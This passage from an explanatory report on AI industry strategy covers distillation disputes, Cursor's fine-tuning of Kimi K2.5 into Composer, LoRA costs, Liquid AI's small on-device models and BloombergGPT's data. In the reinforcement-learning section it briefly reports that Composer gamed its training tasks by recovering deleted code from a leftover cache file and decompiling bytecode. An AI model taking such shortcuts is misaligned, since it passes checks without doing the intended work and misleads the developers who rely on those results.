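China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in Chinese state media). The ministry's response defends distillation itself, which the agencies had not condemned, and leaves open whether the companies used disguised accounts.

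The agencies advised American developers to share information about suspicious customers and to subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers. Developers could also reserve their best models for selected customers. These measures would make it more expensive to follow the leading developers, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Why efficient methods also help the leaders

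Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because the only stronger models a leader can learn from are its own. But anyone can use better architectures and training methods once they are public. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and the follower discovers a method that doubles what each chip achieves. The leader's advantage in effective compute falls to five to one, then returns to ten to one when the leader adopts the method. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so a leader can adopt them in its next training run.

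Followers also copy the leaders. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with far less compute. But a follower needs time to work out which details matter and perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader continues to improve. The leaders can also hire the people who make the discoveries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

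*Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) concludes that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's reduce the need for compute only at the margin and leave the advantages of scale in place. DeepSeek's own choices support this conclusion. Although V4-Flash improved on V3.2 with about 40% less compute, DeepSeek used more than twice V3.2's compute for its best model.

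## Cursor: fine-tuning an open-weight model for programming

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents. Its maker, the American start-up Anysphere, is also known as Cursor. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a programming model that came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several tests. Cursor made it by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on code and realistic programming tasks. Moonshot had already paid for the general pre-training. Five months after the release, after running short of computing power for training, Cursor became part of SpaceX.

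Cursor also sells access to other companies' models, and two of its main suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, compete with it. Both offer their own programming tools at low flat rates, which limits what Cursor can charge (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). If a subscriber generates ten million tokens of output in a month, Cursor pays $250 at Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million, while Anthropic pays only the cost of running the model. Having its own model gave Cursor a way to serve subscribers without paying its competitors' prices.

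### Choosing a base model

Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. A developer found the connection within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy server and reading the model's internal name, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

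The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model after comparing it with two other Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and activates 32 billion for each token.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming knowledge, correct answers | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Error when reconstructing a file after many edits (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
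| Total error in predicting Cursor's private code (lower is better) | 13.81 million | 11.75 million | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek's model did better on two of the three tests, but Cursor preferred Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor ignored benchmarks of agentic skills because reinforcement learning can change those skills drastically.

### Further training on code

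Cursor first resumed pre-training, this time mostly on code. It used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 256,000 so the model could handle more of a codebase at once. It finished with a short round of training on example solutions.

Cursor tested whether further pre-training makes reinforcement learning more effective. It gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of further pre-training, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards, so a company that skips the further pre-training would probably get less from reinforcement learning.

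### Reinforcement learning on programming tasks

For each task, the model makes a group of attempts. The training software scores them and compares each score with the average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If one attempt in four succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage, its reward minus the average, of 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The software makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

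A better model needs harder training tasks. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it, while the codebase's existing tests check the result. The model sometimes found shortcuts. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface.

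The reward also discourages wasted effort. Cursor subtracts a penalty that depends on x, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the curve's shape. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, the next five add another 2, and the next seven add 2 more. The penalty for extra work is largest on easy tasks, so the model learns to finish those quickly and keep working on hard ones.

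Long tasks can also exceed the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Composer pauses to write a summary of its work, then continues from that summary. The final reward also applies to the summaries, so training favours summaries that keep what the model needs later.

In Cursor's tests, reinforcement learning raised both Composer's average score and its best score across several attempts. This suggests that Composer learned to solve new problems, as well as to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only improves reliability, which would raise the average score but leave the best score about the same.

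Each attempt runs in a virtual machine with tools like those in the real product. Cursor can start more than 500 of these machines a second in a single cluster. It generated the attempts on chips rented from Fireworks, in several clusters across the United States and Europe. After every training step, it sent these clusters only the changes to the model, a few gigabytes for a trillion parameters. This let Cursor generate attempts on scattered chips, which are easier to rent than one large, well-connected cluster.

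### What users contribute

Cursor could not have built a general model as strong as Moonshot's, but it could see how programmers used its agents. It chose training tasks to match the most common uses of the product and wrote part of its programming-knowledge test from cases in which earlier Composer models had to look something up.

Cursor uses users' reactions more directly in training through what it calls real-time reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the company puts a version of the model into the product, turns users' interactions with it into rewards and releases an improved version, several times a day. A developer without a popular programming tool would have to simulate those reactions or pay people to supply them. The benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of this feedback, so it is hard to know how much of Composer's quality comes from its users.

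### Benchmark results and price

Cursor tested Composer 2 on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' programming sessions, and on two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual tests a model on fixing problems in open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench tests it on completing tasks through a command line. The scores in the table are percentages. Other developers reported the scores in brackets for their own models. The rest come from Cursor's tests, except the 58.0 for Opus on Terminal-Bench, which is the official leaderboard's score for Opus with Anthropic's tool, Claude Code.

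| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 improved most over its base model on CursorBench, a test that Cursor wrote and ran with the same tools it had used in training. CursorBench may well resemble real work more closely than the SWE-bench tests do, because a typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7–10, and comes with much shorter instructions. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat the score that Moonshot reported for the base model by less than one point. Its lead of 11 to 14 points over the base model on Terminal-Bench is better evidence that its programming skill improved in general.

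Composer 2.5 improved on all three. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2%, up from Composer 2's 52.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at its default setting and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%, though both scored slightly higher than Composer 2.5 when they used more computation. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2.5 matched Opus 4.7 but trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 points.

Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5, a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that, by Cursor's figures, a CursorBench task costs less than a dollar with Composer 2.5 and up to eleven dollars with its rivals. Customers who keep the default setting save less, because it is a faster version that costs six times as much. Its output tokens cost $15 per million, the same as GPT-5.4's.

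### How much of the compute was Cursor's

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same base, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. The compute Cursor used for its own training therefore nearly doubled in two months, from about three times the base model's compute to 5.7 times.

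A rough calculation shows how large this is. If Moonshot trained the base on 30 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the base took

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and Cursor added about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2.5. That is nearly as much as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $73 million, and at the 5.5% that is more typical of reinforcement learning, about $330 million. Cursor may have measured its share in chip time instead of FLOP, in which case its extra FLOP would be fewer.

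Cursor avoided general pre-training but still needed a large training budget. Many companies can adapt another developer's model for far less.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A neural network stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA uses

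W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. Their product is as large as W and can change any number in it, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins to change it.

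LoRA mainly saves memory. During full fine-tuning, the chips must hold the model and, for each parameter, a correction and two running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each step. At 2 bytes per parameter for the model and 4 for each of the other numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold. With LoRA at rank 16, it needs about 17 gigabytes. Both figures leave out the memory for intermediate calculations.

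The saving in compute is smaller. LoRA takes slightly more than four operations per parameter for each token instead of six, because it doesn't calculate corrections for W. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts adds two operations with or without LoRA. If the model trains once on every token it generates, the total falls only from eight to about six.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

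The start-up Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. It tried many learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, so that a poor setting would not put either method at a disadvantage. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, reports that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized sets of examples, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. It also did worse with large batches, in which the model processes many examples before each update, and raising the rank did not fix this. Adding the matrices only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper recommended, gave worse results than adding them to the layers that hold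 most of the parameters, even when the number of trained parameters was about the same.

Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary training text takes about 1 bit per token. Rank-16 LoRA matrices for an 8-billion-parameter model have about 48 million parameters, enough to memorise roughly 100 million tokens. LoRA can probably handle more text than this, because a model can learn useful patterns without memorising the text. Even so, LoRA is least suited to work like resuming pre-training on a large body of code, which Cursor did.

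For reinforcement learning, by contrast, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. An attempt that ends in a right-or-wrong score gives the model only about 1 bit of information, however long it is. In one experiment, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 matrices had 3 million parameters.

These experiments used mathematics problems and models with about 8 billion parameters. Cursor trained every parameter of a model more than 100 times as large, using long programming tasks. The published results do not show whether LoRA would have worked as well for Cursor.

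### Renting the training

A company that wants to fine-tune a very large model needs many chips just to load it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2.5 fills the memory of 13 H100s. Renting two standard eight-chip servers would cost about $900 a day at the one-year contract price of March 2026, whether or not the company used them.

LoRA lets a provider share that cost among customers. The provider loads the base model once and keeps a separate pair of thin matrices for each customer at every layer. Thinking Machines Lab launched such a service, Tinker, in October 2025 as its first product (Kellogg, 2025, *ThinkyMachines*). Customers supply the data and decide how to train, and Tinker runs the training on its own chips.

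The chip time for a modest fine-tuning job is cheap. Training LoRA matrices on 100 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model that activates 32 billion parameters. At the speed DeepSeek reached in training V3, that is about 10 GPU-hours, or $24 at $2.35 an hour. A fine-tuning service also has to cover idle chips, staff and profit, but even if it charged ten times the cost of the chip time, the job would cost $240. A small company will often spend more on good examples and a reliable way to test the result than on the training.

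If a company's only advantage is a public model that it fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars, a rival with similar data can do the same in days. Cursor was better protected because its users and training environments were harder to reproduce.

### Dependence on the next base model

Moonshot couldn't take back a model that other companies had already downloaded, but Cursor didn't know whether anyone would release a stronger one when it needed a replacement. Open-weight models already trailed the best closed ones by several months, and Cursor's own training added to the delay before customers saw any benefit.

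Western developers offered few alternatives in early 2026. VentureBeat lists Meta's Llama 4, which had disappointed developers; Google's Gemma 3, whose largest version has 27 billion parameters; and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token. It also says that OpenAI's open-weight models tend to lose skills under heavy reinforcement learning, but cites only their reputation among developers as evidence. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which activates 12 billion parameters, came out in the same month as Composer 2.

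Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to K2.5, is harder to build on. The July 2026 model has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion, according to a reference in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). It takes more than three times as much computation per token as K2.5, which would reduce Composer's price advantage. China's export rules also apply to it.

Composer 2.5 beat Composer 2 by 11 points on the harder CursorBench without a new base model, which shows that a company can keep improving on an old base for a while. But Cursor had to increase its own training to get there, so it needed more chips as it became less dependent on Moonshot.

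### The agreement with SpaceX

That need was already a problem by April 2026, when Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX and said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It had increased reinforcement learning more than 20-fold between the first Composer, released in October 2025, and Composer 1.5, then added further pre-training for Composer 2. The partnership gave Cursor access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. SpaceX received an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

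In May, Cursor, which had previously avoided pre-training, said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. On the same assumptions as before, that is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $860 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation. At the $5 per GPU-hour that SpaceX later asked for H200s, it would cost more than $2 billion, not counting experiments. Cursor could hardly have paid for training at this scale by itself.

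In June, days after going public, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor entirely with its own shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as more a tool for coding and agents than a consumer chatbot. When the acquisition closed on August 14, Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's chips as the main benefit and said it would lead to stronger models that cost less to run.

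Unlike Inflection, Cursor had a large business when it sold. It brought in $608 million between the closing of the sale and the end of September, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). That is about $4.6 billion a year, more than four times the annualised revenue Mistral hoped to reach in 2026. SpaceX's offer was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025, so the owners had a good reason to accept even if the company could have continued alone. But Cursor was asking for more compute before SpaceX agreed to buy it, so the shortage wasn't just an explanation invented after the sale.

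Ownership by a frontier developer solved Cursor's shortage of chips but made its supply of models from other developers less secure. In September, the research firm IDC (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided to withdraw its models from Cursor and not to supply future ones, while Anthropic continued to supply Claude. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex, and to push SpaceX to rely more on Grok. OpenAI reportedly planned to end access on November 12, then extended it without setting a new date. The dispute shows how much a company that resells a competitor's models can lose, although OpenAI might not have cut off Cursor if it had remained independent.

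On November 30 SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Customers can still choose models from Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, who now runs AI software at SpaceX's AI division, has promised to keep that choice, but whether he can depends partly on companies that sell competing tools.

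## Liquid AI: small models for phones and embedded devices

Liquid AI trains models small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a car's computer, whereas Cursor needed more compute with each version of its programming model. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Liquid AI in 2023. It has raised $293.1 million and reached a valuation of $2.28 billion, according to Forge Global. The money it has raised would have paid for about three weeks of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

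### How memory limits size and speed

A device has to hold the whole model in memory while it runs:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes 0.6 gigabytes (GB) of memory and one with 70 billion takes 35 GB. Phones typically have 8–16 GB, shared with the operating system and other apps, so the larger model doesn't fit.

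Even with enough memory, it would be very slow. To generate a token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory, so

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

With a bandwidth of 50 GB a second, a device can generate at most about 83 tokens a second with the small model and 1.4 with the large one. Most people read faster than 1.4 tokens a second, and at that speed a model that reasons at length before answering would keep them waiting many minutes. Reading memory also drains the battery and heats a device that has no fan.

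A data centre can generate text for many users at once, so each time it reads the model's parameters from memory, it can use them for every user. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) reports that the company's largest model generates 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max and up to 21,000 on one Nvidia B300. A phone usually serves one person, so it can't share each reading among users and needs a small model.

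A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token but has to keep all of them in memory. Liquid AI's LFM2-8B-A1B has 8.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion per token. On a Samsung Galaxy S25, it generated 48.6 tokens a second, compared with 33.8 for the company's conventional 2.6-billion-parameter model, but it needs about three times as much memory.

### Quantisation

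Developers usually store a newly trained model's parameters in 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fit in fewer bits. In one common 4-bit format, the software divides the parameters into blocks of 32, stores a scale for each block, and records each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7, to be multiplied by its block's scale.

If the largest parameter in a block, by magnitude, is −0.16, the scale is 0.02, and a parameter of 0.047 rounds to 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If the largest is −0.8, the scale is 0.1, and the same parameter rounds to zero. Small blocks limit this loss of precision, as they do in DeepSeek's 8-bit training.

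Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts memory to about a quarter and raises the maximum speed about fourfold, but loses some accuracy. The scaling factors add half a bit per parameter, so a 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 0.68 GB, plus space for the conversation and the software. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports that Liquid AI's reasoning model of this size runs in less than 0.9 GB, while similar models typically need more than 1 GB.

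### What a small model costs to train

Training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes

6 × (1.2 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²² FLOP

or one five-hundredth of what Llama 3 405B needed. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, the run takes 50,000 GPU-hours. That costs $100,000 at $2 an hour, or $250,000 at the $5 that SpaceX asked for H200s in late 2026. A cluster of 64 chips could finish in about a month.

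The table applies the same formula to several small models, using the token counts that Liquid AI has published.

| Model | Pre-training tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 | $17,000 |
| Liquid AI's LFM2-1.2B, main stage | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²² | 50,000 | $100,000 |
| Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B | 28 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 140,000 | $280,000 |
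| Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 156,000 | $312,000 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 255,000 | $510,000 |

A developer seeking the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute would use roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 24 billion tokens for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Liquid AI trained LFM2 on over 400 times as many, because extra training improves a model without making it larger or slower to run.

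The $100,000 figure excludes most of the cost of developing LFM2. Liquid AI trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher model. If that teacher processed all 10 trillion tokens once to produce training material, it used 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as the student's training. The company could reuse that material for other models in the family. Liquid AI also trained many trial architectures. Fifty trials of 100 billion tokens each, for example, would add half as much compute as the main run.

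Pre-training the five language models in the LFM2 family took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or $600,000 of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. If these runs accounted for the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, Liquid's R&D compute cost roughly $3–6 million, excluding salaries and data. A start-up can raise that much, and it doesn't need a data centre to serve users who run the model on their own devices.

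### Choosing an architecture on real devices

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Liquid AI searched for a design that would run well on ordinary processors. Engineers trained each candidate and scored it on more than 50 internal tests. They also ran it on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and an AMD laptop processor, measuring the delay before the first token, the speed of generating the rest and the peak memory use. They rejected candidates that exceeded a device's limits, then kept those with the best combinations of quality, speed and memory use.

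An earlier version of the search used shortcuts, such as estimating memory use from the size of the stored keys and values. Liquid AI found that these shortcuts did not reliably predict how a model would perform on tasks or on a device.

The search repeatedly produced a simple design. In LFM2-1.2B, ten of the 16 layers use short convolutions, which combine each token's numbers with those of the two tokens before it. These layers need to store numbers for only two earlier tokens, however long the text is. The other six use attention, which can retrieve information from anywhere in the text. Adding more elaborate alternatives to attention did not improve quality within the same limits, and usually made the model slower or increased its memory use.

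At its maximum context of 32,768 tokens, LFM2 stores about 0.4 GB of keys and values for its six attention layers, using 16-bit numbers. If all 16 layers used attention, it would store 1.1 GB, which is more than the size of the quantised model.

### Training data and the teacher model

About 75% of the training text for the conventional LFM2 models was English, 20% was in other languages and 5% was code. After training these models on 10 trillion tokens, Liquid AI trained them on another trillion tokens of higher-quality text, including longer documents.

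It used distillation during pre-training as well. The teacher's probabilities show the student which other tokens would have been plausible, besides the one that came next. LFM2's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so storing a probability for every one at every position would take too much space. Liquid AI kept only the teacher's top 32 and divided the training objective into two parts:

distillation loss = error in the top 32's total probability + teacher's total × error in their relative probabilities

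If the teacher gives the 32 tokens a combined probability of 90%, the first part trains the student to do the same. The second part trains it to divide that 90% among them as the teacher does. Without the first part, the student could learn to treat every other token as impossible.

LFM2's post-training used about 5.4 million example conversations, arranged from easy to hard. Liquid AI estimated their difficulty by testing whether 12 models could answer them correctly. One was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, so LFM2 benefited indirectly from training that Alibaba had paid for.

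### Speed and accuracy against rivals

Liquid AI ran the comparisons in the table. The speeds are for 4-bit models generating text on a Galaxy S25's main processor, after prompts of about 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. MMLU tests knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MATH 500 tests harder mathematics.

| Model | Tokens per second, short / long prompt | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH 500 |
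|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 69.8 / 55.5 | 55.2% | 74.9% | 58.3% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.6 / 37.8 | 46.6% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 67.5 / 67.1 | 40.1% | 62.9% | 59.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.7 / 26.9 | 59.1% | 74.0% | 51.4% | 70.0% |

LFM2 was faster than Llama and more accurate on all four tests. Its advantage over Gemma and Qwen depended on the task. Gemma was faster after long prompts and slightly better at mathematics. Qwen was much slower, partly because it is larger, but it did better on knowledge questions and solved far more of the harder mathematics problems.

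Qwen's low GSM8K score is suspicious, because the model did better on MATH 500, which is a harder test. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model also did better on MATH 500, scoring 85.6% against 68.5% on GSM8K. Liquid AI wrote its own software to extract answers from each model's output, which may have missed some of Qwen's correct answers.

Processing the prompt can take longer than generating the answer. LFM2-1.2B processed a 4,000-token prompt at 222 tokens a second, so the first word of the answer would take about 18 seconds to appear. Qwen3-1.7B took more than 40 seconds. Both would be slow for an agent that has to process many documents.

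### The 2026 models

Liquid AI released several LFM2.5 models in 2026. For the first, a 1.2-billion-parameter model released in January, it increased pre-training from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens. A 2.6-billion-parameter model released in August generates 113 tokens a second on an AMD laptop processor and needs less than 2.5 GB, according to Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026). The last and largest, released in October, has 24 billion parameters and activates 2 billion of them. At 4 bits it takes about 12 GB, which suits a laptop better than a phone.

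Two weeks later the company released LFM3-1.7B, which takes up about 1 GB when quantized to 4 bits. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes a wider search, run on 14 combinations of device and software, including a Raspberry Pi and Qualcomm's AI processor for phones. Some layers now use attention limited to the most recent 256 tokens.

In Liquid AI's tests, LFM3-1.7B scored 41.3% on AutomationBench, a test of work in business software. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, more than five times as large, scored 15.1%, and Liquid AI's own August model scored 0.9%. LFM3 improved less on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 63.4%, compared with 57.8% for the August model and 80.4% for Qwen. These uneven gains suggest that Liquid AI trained LFM3 heavily for agent tasks. This can be a good choice for a specialised product, but the AutomationBench result is weak evidence of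 how the model would handle unfamiliar work.

Small models can store fewer facts. At the earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, 1.7 billion parameters can memorise about 0.4 GB of information. Access to search partly makes up for this. With tools, LFM3's score on the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 7.2% to 13.9%, still below Qwen3.5-9B's 17.5%.

### Customers and revenue

Liquid AI gives away its model weights, but its *LFM License* requires companies with annual revenue above $10 million to pay for commercial use. It also charges by the token for models it runs in the cloud.

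Liquid AI's best-documented customer is Shopify, whose software runs online shops. In November 2025 Liquid AI announced a multi-year, "multi-million-dollar" licence and said that one of its models was already completing Shopify searches in under 20 milliseconds. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises an interview with Shopify's technology chief, gives 30 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for live search. But the model runs on servers, so the deal is not evidence of demand for embedded models. Shopify had also invested in Liquid AI in 2024, and the companies did not disclose the financial terms (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

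Liquid AI does not publish its revenue. In February 2026 it advertised for a finance manager to help build its "commercial engine" from scratch (Liquid AI's *Finance Manager* (2026)), which suggests sales were at an early stage. Embedded licences may take a long time to bring in much revenue. For example, if a carmaker paid $5 per car for 300,000 cars a year, Liquid AI would receive $1.5 million a year.

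### Free small models from large companies

Low training costs let Liquid AI enter the market, but they also let large companies give similar models away, as Google does with Gemma and Alibaba does with Qwen. In 2025 Apple gave app developers free access to the roughly 3-billion-parameter model built into its devices. Developers who use a different model must have users download it and must fit it into the phone's memory, while Apple's model is already on the phone.

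A business with more than $10 million in revenue has to pay for Liquid AI's model when it could use a rival's for free. Paying may make sense if the model saves money elsewhere. With weights stored at 4 bits, LFM2-1.2B needs about 0.25 GB less memory than Qwen3-1.7B. If memory cost $10 per GB, that would save a manufacturer $2.50 per device, or $2.5 million on a million devices. But manufacturers buy memory in fixed sizes, so they save only if the smaller model lets them choose a smaller size.

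Large companies also have stronger teacher models for training small ones. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, and Alibaba used its larger Qwen3 models to teach the smaller ones. Gemma 3 1B matched LFM2-1.2B in mathematics with about a sixth of the pre-training compute, not counting the teachers', although it did worse on tests of knowledge and instruction following. A company with a frontier model can spread that model's cost over its small ones, while Liquid AI has to pay for a teacher mainly to improve small models.

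### Cars, factories and medical devices

Liquid AI is most likely to succeed where a manufacturer needs a model to run on specific hardware and doesn't train models itself. Cars are a good example because drivers lose their internet connection in tunnels and remote areas, and a carmaker can't cheaply replace the processors in cars it has already sold. In April 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced a multi-year partnership to run Liquid AI's speech and language models in its North American cars, including some from model year 2024. It aimed to put the first speech technology into production in the second half of 2026.

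The announcement shows that a large manufacturer saw value in Liquid AI's work, but it gives a target date, which is weaker evidence than a product in use. Mercedes-Benz will also keep using cloud models, and it was already working with Google on conversational search for its navigation system (Google Cloud's *Mercedes-Benz and Google Partner on AI-powered Conversational Search within Navigation Systems* (2025)). Liquid AI also faces competition from Microsoft, which works with the engineering company FEV to offer a system that runs Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model on Nvidia's automotive computers, partly as a backup for cloud models, according to S&P Global's *FEV partners with Microsoft on in-car AI using small language models*.

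Even a short delay can matter in a factory. On a conveyor moving at one metre a second, a part travels 10 centimetres during a 100-millisecond exchange with the cloud, but only 2 centimetres if a local model responds in 20 milliseconds. But many factory tasks need only a small vision model that recognises defects, so they may not need a language model.

Makers of medical devices must show regulators that a particular version of their software is safe. A model stored on the device stays the same until the manufacturer updates it, and patient data doesn't have to leave the device. Liquid AI's job advertisement lists life sciences among the industries it works with but names no medical device that uses its models. The argument for medical and factory uses is therefore based more on their technical needs than on known sales.

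Chip makers have a reason to help Liquid AI, since good local models make their processors more useful. *Liquid AI puts a personal context layer for agents on Snapdragon* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's Liquid Context software now runs on Qualcomm's AI processor. It also describes a draft model that makes Liquid AI's vision model generate text up to 3.13 times as fast. A draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, so the main model reads its parameters from memory less often.

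Liquid AI's knowledge of the hardware may not remain an advantage for long. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) presents a method for predicting a model's loss and speed from a device's compute and memory limits, and reports that it cut the time needed to choose an architecture from months to a few days. Its developers plan to release the code. If the method works across many devices, manufacturers could do more of this work themselves, starting from a free model's training recipe.

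## Finance and weather: specialist models in niche domains

A developer can also avoid competing directly with the leaders by training a model for a single field. In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, trained a language model called BloombergGPT partly on its own archive. Within months, GPT-4 beat it on most of the financial tests used for both models. Specialist weather models have lasted better. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, began issuing forecasts from AI models, one of which has less than 1/200 as many parameters as BloombergGPT. Neither organisation is a start-up, but a well-funded start-up could afford training runs of this size.

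### What Bloomberg trained

BloombergGPT has 50.6 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, describe the 709 billion tokens that Bloomberg collected for it.

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from financially relevant sites | 298 billion | 42.0% |
| News, except articles by Bloomberg's journalists | 38 billion | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14 billion | 2.0% |
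| Press releases | 9 billion | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 billion | 0.7% |
| General public data sets | 345 billion | 48.7% |

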